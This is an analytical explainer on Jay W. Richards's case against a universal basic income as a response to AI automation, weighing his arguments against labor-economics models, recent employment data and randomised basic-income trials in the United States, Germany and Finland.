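# Jay W. Richards's case against universal basic income as a response to AI

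## Jay Richards and the basic-income proposals he opposes

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the government to every adult, with no means test or work requirement. Thomas Paine proposed a precursor in 1797, and people of very different politics have supported the idea since. In the United States, its best-known recent supporters include people who build artificial intelligence (AI) or run companies that do. They expect machines to take over a large share of paid work and want people without wages to still have money.

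Jay W. Richards, an American philosopher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, has argued since 2018 that automation will not leave people permanently without work, that a universal basic income (UBI) would pay them not to work, and that income without purpose does not make people happy. In National Review on 18 November 2026, Joshua Bandoch and Kevin Corinth (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, urged the new Democratic Congress to abandon the idea, partly because they expected it to reduce employment and add trillions of dollars to federal spending, objections Richards shares.

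### Richards and his writings

Richards has a bachelor's degree in political science and religious studies, two master's degrees from seminaries, and a doctorate in philosophy and theology from Princeton Theological Seminary. He is a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, and once directed the programme of its Center for Science and Culture. When his book on work and machines came out, he was teaching at the Busch School of Business of the Catholic University of America. He is now the Heritage Foundation's vice president for social and domestic policy. He came to the subject of jobs through earlier work on "strong" AI, the view that a machine could have a mind as people do. Well before the book, he had written about this view and debated the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defends it.

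*The Human Advantage* (Richards, 2018), published on 19 June 2018, is the first and longest of Richards's texts on the subject. He wrote it for general readers who feared for their jobs, and most of what he told them concerned character. Josh Herring, in the Acton Institute's *Book review, 'The Human Advantage' by Jay W. Richards* (2018), writes that the book surveys economic history from the Stone Age onwards, attacks several economic "myths", and then recommends five virtues for an economy in rapid change: courage, antifragility (growing stronger through setbacks), altruism, collaboration and creative freedom.

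Richards criticizes UBI near the end of the book. According to Mind Matters' *Is the future of jobs over?* (2018), he notes that figures as different as Jeremy Rifkin and Charles Murray have advocated a UBI for decades. He doubts that short, limited trials can reveal much about a policy meant to transform a society, and he argues that paying people not to work would slow their move into digital-age jobs. Garreth Bloor, who reviewed the book for Econlib, found "some sympathy" for a UBI in it, but only under conditions that the size of the present welfare bureaucracy makes unlikely. The two accounts are compatible, since Richards both objects to a UBI and allows for this exception in his later writing.

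*Rise of the Robots* (Richards, 2018), a short polemic that apparently first ran in National Review, appeared on 21 June 2018, two days after the book. Richards opened with a 1964 letter in which a group of scientists and activists warned President Johnson of mass joblessness, and argued that the same mistaken alarm had returned. In his view, a UBI would spread the bad incentives of the welfare state "from a poor underclass to most of the population". He also suspected that its supporters used forecasts of doom mainly as a pretext for larger government.

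Richards reused much of this text, often word for word, in *Universal Basic Income?*, a March 2019 essay for Mind Matters, a site about natural and artificial intelligence with ties to the Discovery Institute. By then Andrew Yang was running for president on a UBI, and Richards objected that even with Yang's new taxes "the numbers still don't add up". He also added a condition that the 2018 article lacked, writing that a UBI would spread bad incentives unless it replaced all other entitlements and means-tested programmes. He closed by arguing that the quarrel over a UBI is largely cover for a quarrel over whether a human being is merely a machine. Someone who thinks so has reason to expect that better machines will make people obsolete. Richards thinks people are more than machines and expects them to keep finding work that only they can do.

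His interview with Chelsea Follett for Human Progress is harder to date. The site lists it under 3 May 2024, but Richards says in the conversation that "here we are in 2022", and Follett mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. If Richards had the year right, they spoke in December 2022, about seventeen months before the listed date. He tells Follett that artificial intelligence is "almost all marketing hype" and describes the systems as sorting algorithms that run statistics. The date has some bearing on how to read these remarks, because he may have made them when ChatGPT was only weeks old.

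The interview also contains Richards's clearest admission that automation hurts people. He says it doesn't help a worker who has lost a job and cannot pay the mortgage to hear that there will be more jobs in two years. He regards that disruption as the real social problem and thinks panic about conscious robots distracts from it.

By 2026 he rated the technology more highly. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, Richards (2026) grants that language models can, with a skilled user, draft legal briefs, debug code and diagnose medical images. The Tribune syndication service distributed the piece, a three-minute newspaper column. One site ran it on 29 April under the garbled headline *Why's universal basic income still a bad idea?*, and Heritage posted it on 5 May. It is his most compact statement of the whole case, and in it he sorts his opponents' errors into "economic fallacies,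 fiscal fantasy, and a basic misunderstanding of human nature".

On 23 June 2026 Heritage published *Technology and the Human Person*, a longer paper on technology policy by Richards and his colleague Bret Swanson, who directs Heritage's Center for Technology and the Human Person. Swanson and Richards (2026) expect AI to change the world more than computers, the internet, mobile phones and earlier machine learning combined, and they foresee "wrenching changes" for many jobs, firms and industries. They also admit that conservatives did poorly at anticipating the harm globalisation did to some workers and towns. They mention a UBI in only a few lines, as part of the future that Elon Musk and others predict, in which few people need to work. They judge that such a future "would almost certainly be dystopian".

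### What counts as a basic income

Richards explains the term to Follett much as its supporters do. The payment is universal because a person gets it "simply by virtue of, say, being an American", and basic because it covers some basic needs without replacing a good salary. In the 2019 essay he had described it as a guaranteed income for employable people "who choose not to work", which is narrower than the usual meaning. Under a UBI, a full-time nurse gets the same payment as someone who has never looked for a job, and she keeps it when she takes on extra shifts.

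Means-tested benefits, such as US food stamps, go only to people below a set income and shrink as recipients earn more. Richards counted 80 federal means-tested programmes in 2018 and blamed them for "cycles of dependency and despair".

A negative income tax is a payment through the tax system that is largest for people with no earnings and shrinks steadily as earnings rise. In its simplest form it follows one formula:

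payment = guarantee − (rate × earnings)

If the guarantee is $12,000 a year and the rate is 50 percent, someone with no earnings receives the full $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 receives nothing. A $12,000 UBI would give all three people the full amount. If the government funded it with a flat 50 percent tax on earnings, the person earning $10,000 would pay $5,000 in tax and again come out $7,000 ahead, while the person earning $24,000 would pay back the full $12,000. The two schemes can therefore leave people with identical incomes, although much more money passes through the Treasury under a UBI.

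Because of this similarity, writers often treat the negative income tax as a type of basic income. In 2026, for example, Richards listed the economist Milton Friedman among the free-market thinkers who have proposed "versions of UBI". In a 2016 talk at the Cato Institute, the political scientist Charles Murray more precisely called Friedman's proposal a negative income tax. Murray's own plan, which Richards thinks may be the best of these proposals, is a full UBI that would pay a flat annual grant and replace the existing welfare state.

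Technological unemployment, a term used throughout the dispute, is joblessness caused by machines taking over work faster than people find new work. It can be temporary, lasting a few years, or permanent. Richards accepts the temporary kind, even on a large scale, but denies the permanent kind. In 2018 and again in 2019, he wrote that half of today's jobs may disappear within a few decades.

### What Yang, Musk, Altman and Amodei propose

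Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2020, made the most definite proposal. In the Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he proposed $1,000 a month, funded by a 10 percent value-added tax. This tax falls on each stage of production, and consumers mostly bear it through higher prices. Yang called the payment the "Freedom Dividend". He preferred to present it as a dividend to the American people, whom he regards as the owners of the country, rather than as a government programme.

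Yang based his case for a basic income on the speed and breadth of automation. His campaign, as quoted in Richards's 2019 essay, warned that one in three American workers could lose a job to new technology within twelve years, and that new jobs would not appear quickly enough or in large enough numbers to make up for it. According to a review of Yang's book in World Literature Today, he also answered the objection that earlier technologies had always created new occupations. He argued that the past is a poor comparison because earlier machines made particular manual trades obsolete, whereas the coming ones would take over routine work of every sort, including any new routine work that arose.

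In the X post that prompted Richards's 2026 column, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He means payments large enough for comfort, not only for basic needs, whereas Yang's $1,000 a month comes to roughly the American poverty line. The post named no amount or source of funds. Some longtime campaigners for a basic income distrust Musk's proposal. Scott Santens, who heads a non-profit that promotes basic income, called the post "a marketing tactic" for calming people whose jobs AI threatens. The Washington Post published his remarks in May 2026, and Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* reproduced them.

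Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also supported a UBI for years. In 2019 a finance professor who doubted that automation would make workers redundant named Musk, Yang and Altman as proponents, as reported in Slashdot's *Are Universal Basic Income Proponents Making the Wrong Arguments?* By the spring of 2026, according to the Washington Post, Altman had turned from a UBI to "collective ownership" of aspects of AI. "Everybody's got to participate in the upside," he said in a podcast interview. In April OpenAI published policy proposals for the coming upheaval and drew comparisons with the New Deal and the shift to an industrial economy.

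This makes one line in Richards's column doubtful. After quoting Musk's post, he writes, "Andrew Yang cheered. Sam Altman concurred," but he quotes nothing from Altman to support this. Altman agreed with Musk that AI will upset the economy and that the public must share in the gains, and in 2019 it would have been fair to say they supported the same policy. But by April 2026 Altman was recommending "collective ownership" instead. How much the two ideas differ in practice depends on details that this term leaves open. A public stake in AI companies could pay every citizen a cash dividend, which would be close to a UBI that rose and fell with profits. It could also give people an asset but no regular payment.

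Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been more tentative than Musk or Yang. The Washington Post lists him among those who have called for public relief, potentially including a UBI. In the blog post it quotes, Amodei wrote that eventually "our current economic setup will no longer make sense" and that society would then need a broader conversation about how to organise the economy, which is more a forecast than a policy proposal.

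The technology industry is also divided on UBI. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and one of the industry's most enthusiastic supporters of AI, publicly opposed a UBI in 2023, and Richards quotes him in support of his own case.

### Richards's argument in outline

Richards has never presented his case as a formal argument, and he gives its parts different weight in different texts. Together, the parts form four premises and a conclusion.

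1. **New work will appear.** Machines destroy particular jobs, but they also make goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and new occupations arise to supply those. Anyone who expects permanent mass unemployment commits the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.
2. **A UBI pays people not to work.** Many people who can have something for nothing will take it, even to their own lasting harm. The payment would therefore hold them back from new occupations at the very moment when they most needed to move.
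3. **In practice a UBI would come on top of existing programmes, at ruinous cost.** A grant that replaced the whole welfare state might be affordable, but Richards thinks Congress very unlikely to pass one. He expects Washington to "stack a UBI atop existing programs", which would add trillions of dollars to a budget already heading for insolvency.
4. **People need purpose, which a cheque cannot supply.** Richards holds that happiness comes from faith, virtue, relationships and work that creates value. He speaks of "earned success", by which he means the satisfaction of having created value by one's own effort, and contrasts it with income received for nothing.

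Richards concludes that the government should not introduce a UBI. He argues that it should instead help people adapt through policies that encourage flexibility, retraining and new businesses, while families, churches and civic organisations support them through the change.

The four premises are partly independent. If new work appears, the main reason for a UBI disappears, and Richards hardly needs the other three. If it does not, he still has the objection from purpose, which he and Swanson apply to Musk's vision of vast wealth and little work. The objection from cost is the most conditional of the four because it does not apply to a plan like Murray's. As the 2019 essay words it, part of the objection from incentives does not apply to such a plan either.

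## Whether AI can leave people without work

Richards defends his first premise, that new work will appear, by accusing his opponents of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. If it were fixed, a machine able to do a third of the work would leave a third of workers with nothing to do. In his 2026 column, Richards says this error lies behind "every call for UBI".

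Richards argues that machines cut costs and therefore prices, and that buyers create new jobs by spending what they save on other things. For instance, if better farm machinery cuts a family's weekly food bill from $200 to $120, the family has $80 more a week to spend at the dentist or a restaurant. In his 2018 article, Richards adds that workers who use the new tools earn more than they could without them.

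Prices do not always fall, however. A business with few competitors may keep its savings, and its owners may not spend them in ways that employ the workers it no longer needs. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when AI automates tasks, it may create more work or employers may "take the savings". Which happens depends on many factors, he says, and takes time to emerge.

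### Farms, the 1964 letter and bank tellers

Farming is Richards's main historical example. He puts the share of Americans who made their living from it at around 95 percent when the country was founded, 41 percent in 1900 and under 2 percent today. He gave looser figures to Human Progress, about 90 percent for the founding and about half for 1900. He wrote in 2018 that the population is now ten times larger than at the founding, but it is closer to a hundred times larger. The correction helps his argument, because it means far more people have found work outside farming than he supposed.

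These figures refute the idea that the amount of work is fixed, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The move out of farming took more than two centuries, and much of it happened as farmers' children chose other occupations. Richards expects the coming shift to take "years rather than centuries", and thinks perhaps half of today's jobs will be gone within a few decades. In 2026 he cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that 10 to 15 percent of American jobs could vanish within five years. People who left farming could also take factory or office jobs, because tractors could not do that work.

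Richards cites the 1964 letter to President Johnson as a failed forecast. In it, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrongly predicted "a separate nation of the poor, the unskilled, the jobless". Pethokoukis (2026) also compares the 1960s with today in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, noting that unemployment is again low while fears of automation are high.

But in 2018 Richards overstated the letter's influence. He wrote that it "had its desired effect" and that Johnson "promptly launched" the War on Poverty. Johnson declared the War on Poverty in his State of the Union address on 8 January 1964, and the committee wrote its letter in March, so the letter cannot have prompted it. In his interview Richards made the weaker claim that the letter was one of the justifications for Johnson's social programmes, and his 2026 column mentions only the warning. The forecast still failed,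 but the dates undercut his suggestion that a false alarm about machines gave America its modern welfare programmes.

In 2018 Richards listed cash machines among machines that replace workers ("ATMs replace bank tellers"), but in 2026 he listed the prediction that they would eliminate tellers among the false alarms. According to City Journal, the economist James Bessen found that the number of American tellers rose in the three decades after cash machines arrived. The machines and deregulation helped banks open more branches, and tellers did more customer service and sales.

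Since about 2010, however, teller numbers have fallen steeply as customers have moved to online and mobile banking. Cash machines did one of a teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, and teller jobs grew for thirty years after they arrived. That growth did not protect the job from banking apps, which let customers do without the branch. In *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, Kiernan describes how hybrid roles that demand digital and problem-solving skills are replacing traditional teller jobs, and worries about workers without college degrees.

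### If machines can also do the new work

Workers could do badly even if Richards is right about demand. Even if people want an unlimited range of goods and services, businesses will meet new demand by buying more machines if machines can supply it more cheaply than people can. Richards's 2018 list of replacements includes oxen and horses, which were not put to new kinds of work after tractors and trucks arrived, although the economy grew enormously.

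Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why new occupations might not keep people in work. They break jobs down into very small tasks and argue that new occupations only recombine them. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. The job was new, but people had already done each of its tasks, which were deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do every basic task can therefore do any new job as soon as it exists.

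Economists usually answer with comparative advantage. A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up the least other work by doing it, even if another does the task better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 letters or sort 10 files, while a clerk can write one letter or sort two files. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two letters for each file it sorts, while the clerk gives up only half a letter. As long as machine time is limited, more gets done if the machine writes and the clerk sorts.

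The clerk has work, then, but the machine's rental price limits her pay. In an hour she sorts two files, which the machine could do in 12 minutes. If machine time costs $15 an hour, those 12 minutes cost $3, and an employer who can rent the machine has no reason to pay her more than that for an hour's work. That is below the legal minimum wage, so in practice she may have no job. The falling prices that Richards counts on would help her somewhat, because $3 would buy more machine-made goods than it does now. They would help less with rent, since land would be as scarce as before.

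Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds the same limit in a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, concludes that in the long run wages cannot exceed this amount:

highest wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do the worker's job

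He also explains why comparative advantage does not let people specialise in an essential job and earn ever more from it. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy and food production as examples. If only people did this work while machines expanded everything else, the economy would become unbalanced, and it would be profitable to move machines into the bottleneck. People may continue to do work that is less essential, such as crafts or hospitality, but if their wages there rose above the limit, machines would take over that work too.

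Wages do not fall to zero in this model, because extra computing power always produces something of value and a worker whose labor saves some of it is worth paying. Restrepo proves that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AGI. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so the rest of the economy must value their work at least that highly. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but the zone would also need land, and its members would have to bid against AI companies for it. The proof also concerns only total pay, so particular workers can lose. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that he compares full automation with none, while workers today already benefit from partial automation and might lose from going further.

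Meanwhile, workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero. Suppose all workers' labor is worth 100 units of computing power. If machines also supply 100 units, workers earn half of all income. Once machines supply 9,900 units, workers earn as much as before but only 1 percent of the total, and the machines' owners receive the rest. Restrepo mentions a universal income as one way to share these gains. This leaves a gap in Richards's case, because there can be an argument for a UBI even if everyone who wants a job finds one.

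### What could keep wages higher

Scarce computing power would help workers. If demand from other industries pushed the price of machine time from $15 to $100 an hour, the clerk's hour of filing would be worth $20. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in some tasks computer-vision systems could already do, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. The estimate may not apply to general-purpose models, which businesses can use for many tasks without building a separate system for each.

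Some buyers will also prefer work done by a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people don't watch sport just to see a ball move efficiently. Richards told Human Progress that he might value handmade shoes even if he could buy machine-made ones. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines are able to do everything. Restrepo is more doubtful, and asks whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked the human touch. How much of this work there will be depends mostly on people's tastes, which are hard to forecast.

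Machines may be unable to do some tasks. In his interview Richards cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier for computers than the physical skills of a three-year-old. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this idea to Restrepo's equations. If even one essential physical task stays impossible for machines, people keep a necessary role however much computing power grows. If the task is possible but very expensive to automate, they keep that role only while computing power is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead places the bottleneck in the cost of having people check what AI produces, because unchecked work can look valuable when it is not. That would protect human checkers for as long as machines could not reliably check each other.

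Korinek and Suh simulate four futures and show that wages depend heavily on whether some tasks always remain too hard for machines. In their model, tasks complement each other, so those only people can do become more valuable as machines make the others cheaper. Automation therefore raises wages at first. Later it can lower them as displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, unless investment in new equipment keeps pace.

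| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of tasks in each period, but never all | Rise at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Sudden burst | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of hard ones left | Collapse, then recover and rise with output |

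Richards expects an outcome between business as usual and the sudden burst, and concedes that it would cause temporary hardship. Economic research gives him some support if automation stops well short of AGI. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that more automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even while it reduces workers' share of output. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in that share. In their theory, though, once the share drops past a certain point, further falls lower wages.

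### Tractors, oxen and meaningful information

To rule out the two AGI scenarios, Richards needs a reason to think that some work will always be beyond machines. In the interview with Human Progress, he says that machines have no will, self-consciousness or first-person perspective. He holds that only agents, who act for purposes and attend to the needs of others, can create the meaningful information that people value. Richards had already written in *Don’t Fear the Robots. Fear the Robot Philosophers* (2018) that computers are no more likely to become conscious than strong tractors are to become oxen.

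Richards's comparison with tractors and oxen weakens his argument. Tractors replaced oxen without becoming oxen, because farmers wanted ploughed fields. Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from whether it can do a job, so Richards could be right about consciousness and still be wrong about employment. A client who needs a contract, for example, wants it to be clear and enforceable, and can judge this without deciding whether the drafter has a mind.

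Richards might reply that someone must still decide what a contract is for, and his 2026 column says that language models need "a skilled user" to do such work. But one user can direct machines that do the work of many drafters, so we can infer little about the number of jobs from the need for someone to set the purpose. *What AI Means for the Future of Work* (Loyola, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, makes a similar argument. It defines work as "intentional creation" and says that work, unlike a task, cannot be automated. An employer could accept this definition and still use a machine for the tasks. Human agency matters more where customers or the law require a responsible person, such as a judge, and Korinek and Suh call those jobs nostalgic.

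Richards has changed his mind about how much machines can do, but his view of what they are has hardly changed. In the interview, he called AI "almost all marketing hype" and said that the systems do nothing beyond what their designers intended. The second claim was doubtful even then, since language models learn from data and their developers discover many of their abilities only after training. By June 2026 Swanson and Richards were recommending "prudent inflationism", meaning taking the transformation seriously while avoiding hype. Yet they also wrote that AI would cause far less anxiety if it were called "stochastic statistical modeling", which is close to the phrase "statistical algorithms" from the interview.

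Some of the predictions Richards made in the interview have held up better than others. He expected machines to take over routine writing such as stock-market news, but by late 2026 language models also write long and complex documents, such as the legal briefs his own column mentions. He was more accurate about software. He thought machines were more likely to replace some of coders' work than the work of people with strong social skills, and AI agents now write and revise whole programs while engineers direct and review them. The robot housekeeper he used to illustrate Moravec's paradox is still his best example, because people still do most ordinary housework. But he no longer treats physical work as safe, and he and Swanson expect robots and autonomous vehicles to disrupt physical industries.

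### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

In November 2026 researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Richards would expect the growth elsewhere. But the researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Layoff figures would not include this kind of loss, and the unemployment rate may leave out much of it if young people stay in education or take other work.

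The 1.5 million is the gap between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the level projected from its 2005 to 2019 growth. The gap is evidence of a change, but not of its cause. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing also calls for caution, because April 2023 was less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and few employers could have reorganised their hiring around AI by then.

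Their figures on entry-level jobs point more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed in the broader economy. But that average includes the hiring boom, and if the industries that use AI most also over-hired most, the end of the boom could have produced the same pattern.

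Other evidence also suggests that beginners are having the hardest time. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that initial employment among the most AI-exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. Loyola cites a Stanford study in which employment fell by roughly 13 percent among workers in their early twenties in highly exposed occupations but held steady among older workers. He contrasts this with a broader study by the economists Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that exposed occupations gained jobs and pay. Both findings could be true, since an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

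In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Official statistics may be slow to confirm or refute this projection. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* describes how standard data can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies.

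AI may be affecting pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. It reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that use Claude most, and no detectable effect on employment. The effect on wages was largest for low earners and not significant for top earners. Edlich and Slok infer that firms are taking their gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Because they compare occupations before and after 2023, their results could also reflect other changes that hit low-paid service work in the same years. If they are right about the cause, workers are keeping their jobs but losing pay, a harm that Richards's argument about the number of jobs does not address.

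## Whether a basic income would discourage work, and what it would cost

Even if machines leave plenty of work, a UBI could lead some people to turn it down. In his 2019 essay for Mind Matters, Richards wrote that a UBI "would pay people not to work". That phrase better describes a programme that stops paying people when they find a job than it does a UBI. His narrower claim, that a UBI added to existing programmes would spread welfare's "perverse incentives" beyond the poor, is more plausible.

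### How a payment changes the gain from working

Economists distinguish two ways a payment can affect work. The income effect is people's tendency to work less because they have more money. A man who can already cover his rent may turn down a weekend shift. The substitution effect is the change in how much people work when an extra hour pays more or less than before. If a new tax cuts his take-home pay for the shift from $100 to $75, he has less reason to accept it, regardless of his savings.

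A UBI has an income effect on anyone it makes richer. Corinth and Mayhew explain in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) that it has no substitution effect of its own, because the payment does not shrink when earnings rise. However, the taxes that fund it do have a substitution effect.

Suppose a woman without a job gets a means-tested benefit of $12,000 a year, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns. Ignoring other taxes, if she takes a job that pays $20,000, she loses $10,000 of the benefit and is only $10,000 better off. Now suppose the government replaces the benefit with a $12,000 UBI and funds it with a 25 percent tax on earnings. She keeps the whole payment and $15,000 of her wages, so the same job leaves her $15,000 better off.

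Her neighbour earns $60,000 and would not qualify for the old benefit even if he quit, because his wife earns too much. Without a UBI, he gains $60,000 by working. With one, he gets $12,000 whether or not he works, but he pays $15,000 in tax if he works, so his gain from working falls to $45,000.

A UBI gives the woman more reason to work than the benefit did, which counts against the claim that it pays people not to work. The neighbour supports the narrower claim, because he now has less reason to work and was not on welfare before. But he is also $3,000 a year poorer overall, which may lead him to work more. It is impossible to tell from theory alone whether the two together would work more or less.

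Richards's condition about replacing other programmes matters a lot here. If the government added the UBI and the tax but kept the old benefit, the woman would lose 50 cents of each dollar she earned to the benefit rules and 25 cents to the tax, so her $20,000 job would leave her only $5,000 better off.

### What happened when people got the money

Three randomised trials give the most useful evidence on how people respond. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the effects on work of an American trial, the OpenResearch study, which Sam Altman helped to fund. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) analyses one that the Finnish government ran.

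| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €560 a month, replacing unemployment benefit |
| Length | Three years, from 2020 | Three years, from 2021 | Two years, from 2017 |
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | 107 people living alone, aged 21 to 40, none unemployed at the start | 2,000 people on minimum unemployment benefits |
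| Comparison group | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people | Others on the same benefits |
| Effect on work | Employment down 4.1 percentage points; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week | No detectable change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, not statistically significant |

The American trial comes closest to isolating the income effect. The payment raised recipients' household income by about 40 percent, and about four fewer of every 100 recipients had jobs than in the comparison group. That estimate, 4.1 percentage points, combines a drop of 2.3 points in surveys with one of 6.6 points in state employment records, which miss some contract and gig work. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received. People spent most of the time they gained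 on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in education and no improvement in job quality.

The German trial's result is compatible with the American one, although news of the trial could suggest the opposite conclusion. Bernhard and colleagues had only 107 recipients, so they could rule out only changes in employment larger than 5 percentage points in either direction, and they might have missed a fall as large as the American one. The reduction in hours was also about the same. Around 3 percent of recipients moved to part-time work, and enrolment in training or education rose by a similar amount.

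Finland instead gave people without a job about as much as before, but let them keep the €560 when they found work. For a job paying €2,000 a month, the share of earnings lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell from 66 to 43 percent on average. Recipients still worked only 1.5 days more in the first year than the comparison group, whose members averaged 49 days. The difference grew to 6.6 days in the second year, but by then a reform of unemployment benefits had begun to affect the two groups differently.

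This is awkward both for supporters who expect a UBI to draw people out of welfare and for Richards. If poor incentives were the main reason people stayed on benefits, a large improvement in incentives should have moved many more of them into work. But the Finnish recipients had other difficulties. Many had been unemployed for a long time, a third had only a basic education, and the largest gains came at wages many may have had little chance of earning.

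Results from many smaller American pilots seem more encouraging. In September 2026 the Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* reviewed more than 40 of them and concluded that cash strengthens employment, with full-time work rising substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots, and its review combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. The 60 percent figure also counts every programme equally, so a pilot with 100 recipients has as much weight as one with 3,000.

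Corinth and Mayhew found that the average effect on employment across 30 randomised American pilots that reported it was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients each, it was a fall of 3.2 points. Half of the pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and individual results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, which suggests that chance strongly affected them. On average, researchers also lost track of more than a third of a pilot's participants. Corinth has argued publicly against a UBI, but he and Mayhew advise caution about using even the best pilots to predict the effects of a national one.

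### New businesses and new jobs

In his 2026 column, Richards doubts that "an extra 10 grand" would turn a struggling person into an entrepreneur. The American trial paid slightly more than that each year. Recipients became more interested in running a business and more willing to take financial risks, but hardly any more of them started one. Vivalt and colleagues cannot exclude a rise of up to 2.5 percentage points in the share who did, and the effect seemed to be growing by the third year. The businesses people did start were small, such as a vending machine bought for a block of flats.

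That supports Richards's doubt as it applies to low-income adults in general. But he describes a person "struggling with addiction or learned helplessness", and the trial did not single out such people. It excluded anyone on federal disability insurance, which may have ruled out some of them. He also predicts that the money would make idleness more tempting, and it did, but only for about four people in every 100.

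Richards also worries that a UBI would slow people's move into new occupations. The results on this are mixed. Recipients' spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to be applying for work but sent fewer applications. They were also 1.8 percentage points more likely to move to a different labour market, on a base of 12 percent. According to Econlib, Richards's book treats willingness to leave a declining town as a form of courage, so he should welcome that result. However, the places people moved to did not offer clearly better prospects.

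### What the trials leave out

Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, share Richards's doubt that pilots can settle the main questions.

Trials may not show how a permanent UBI would affect work, partly because recipients know the money will stop. Few people would abandon a career for three years of payments, so a permanent UBI might reduce work more. But some people may use temporary payments to take a break they would otherwise have postponed, and for them a trial would exaggerate the effect. In the American trial, the employment gap between recipients and the comparison group grew over time, then seemed to narrow as the payments neared their end.

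The trials also didn't raise taxes to fund the payments. About 140,000 private donors paid for the German one, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, and the Finnish government left its tax rates alone. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment*, from the research institute where two of the Finnish researchers worked, acknowledges that the trial improved incentives more than any realistic national policy could. Nobody in these trials was in the position of the neighbour on $60,000, who would pay more in tax than he received, so they could not fully test Richards's narrower claim.

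A trial that pays a few thousand people also cannot show what would happen to wages, prices or attitudes to unemployment if everyone were paid. Alaska provides partial evidence, because it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue for decades. Earlier research cited by Bernhard and colleagues found that the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was $1,606 in 2019, less than a seventh of a $12,000 UBI, and Alaska does not tax residents' earnings to fund it.

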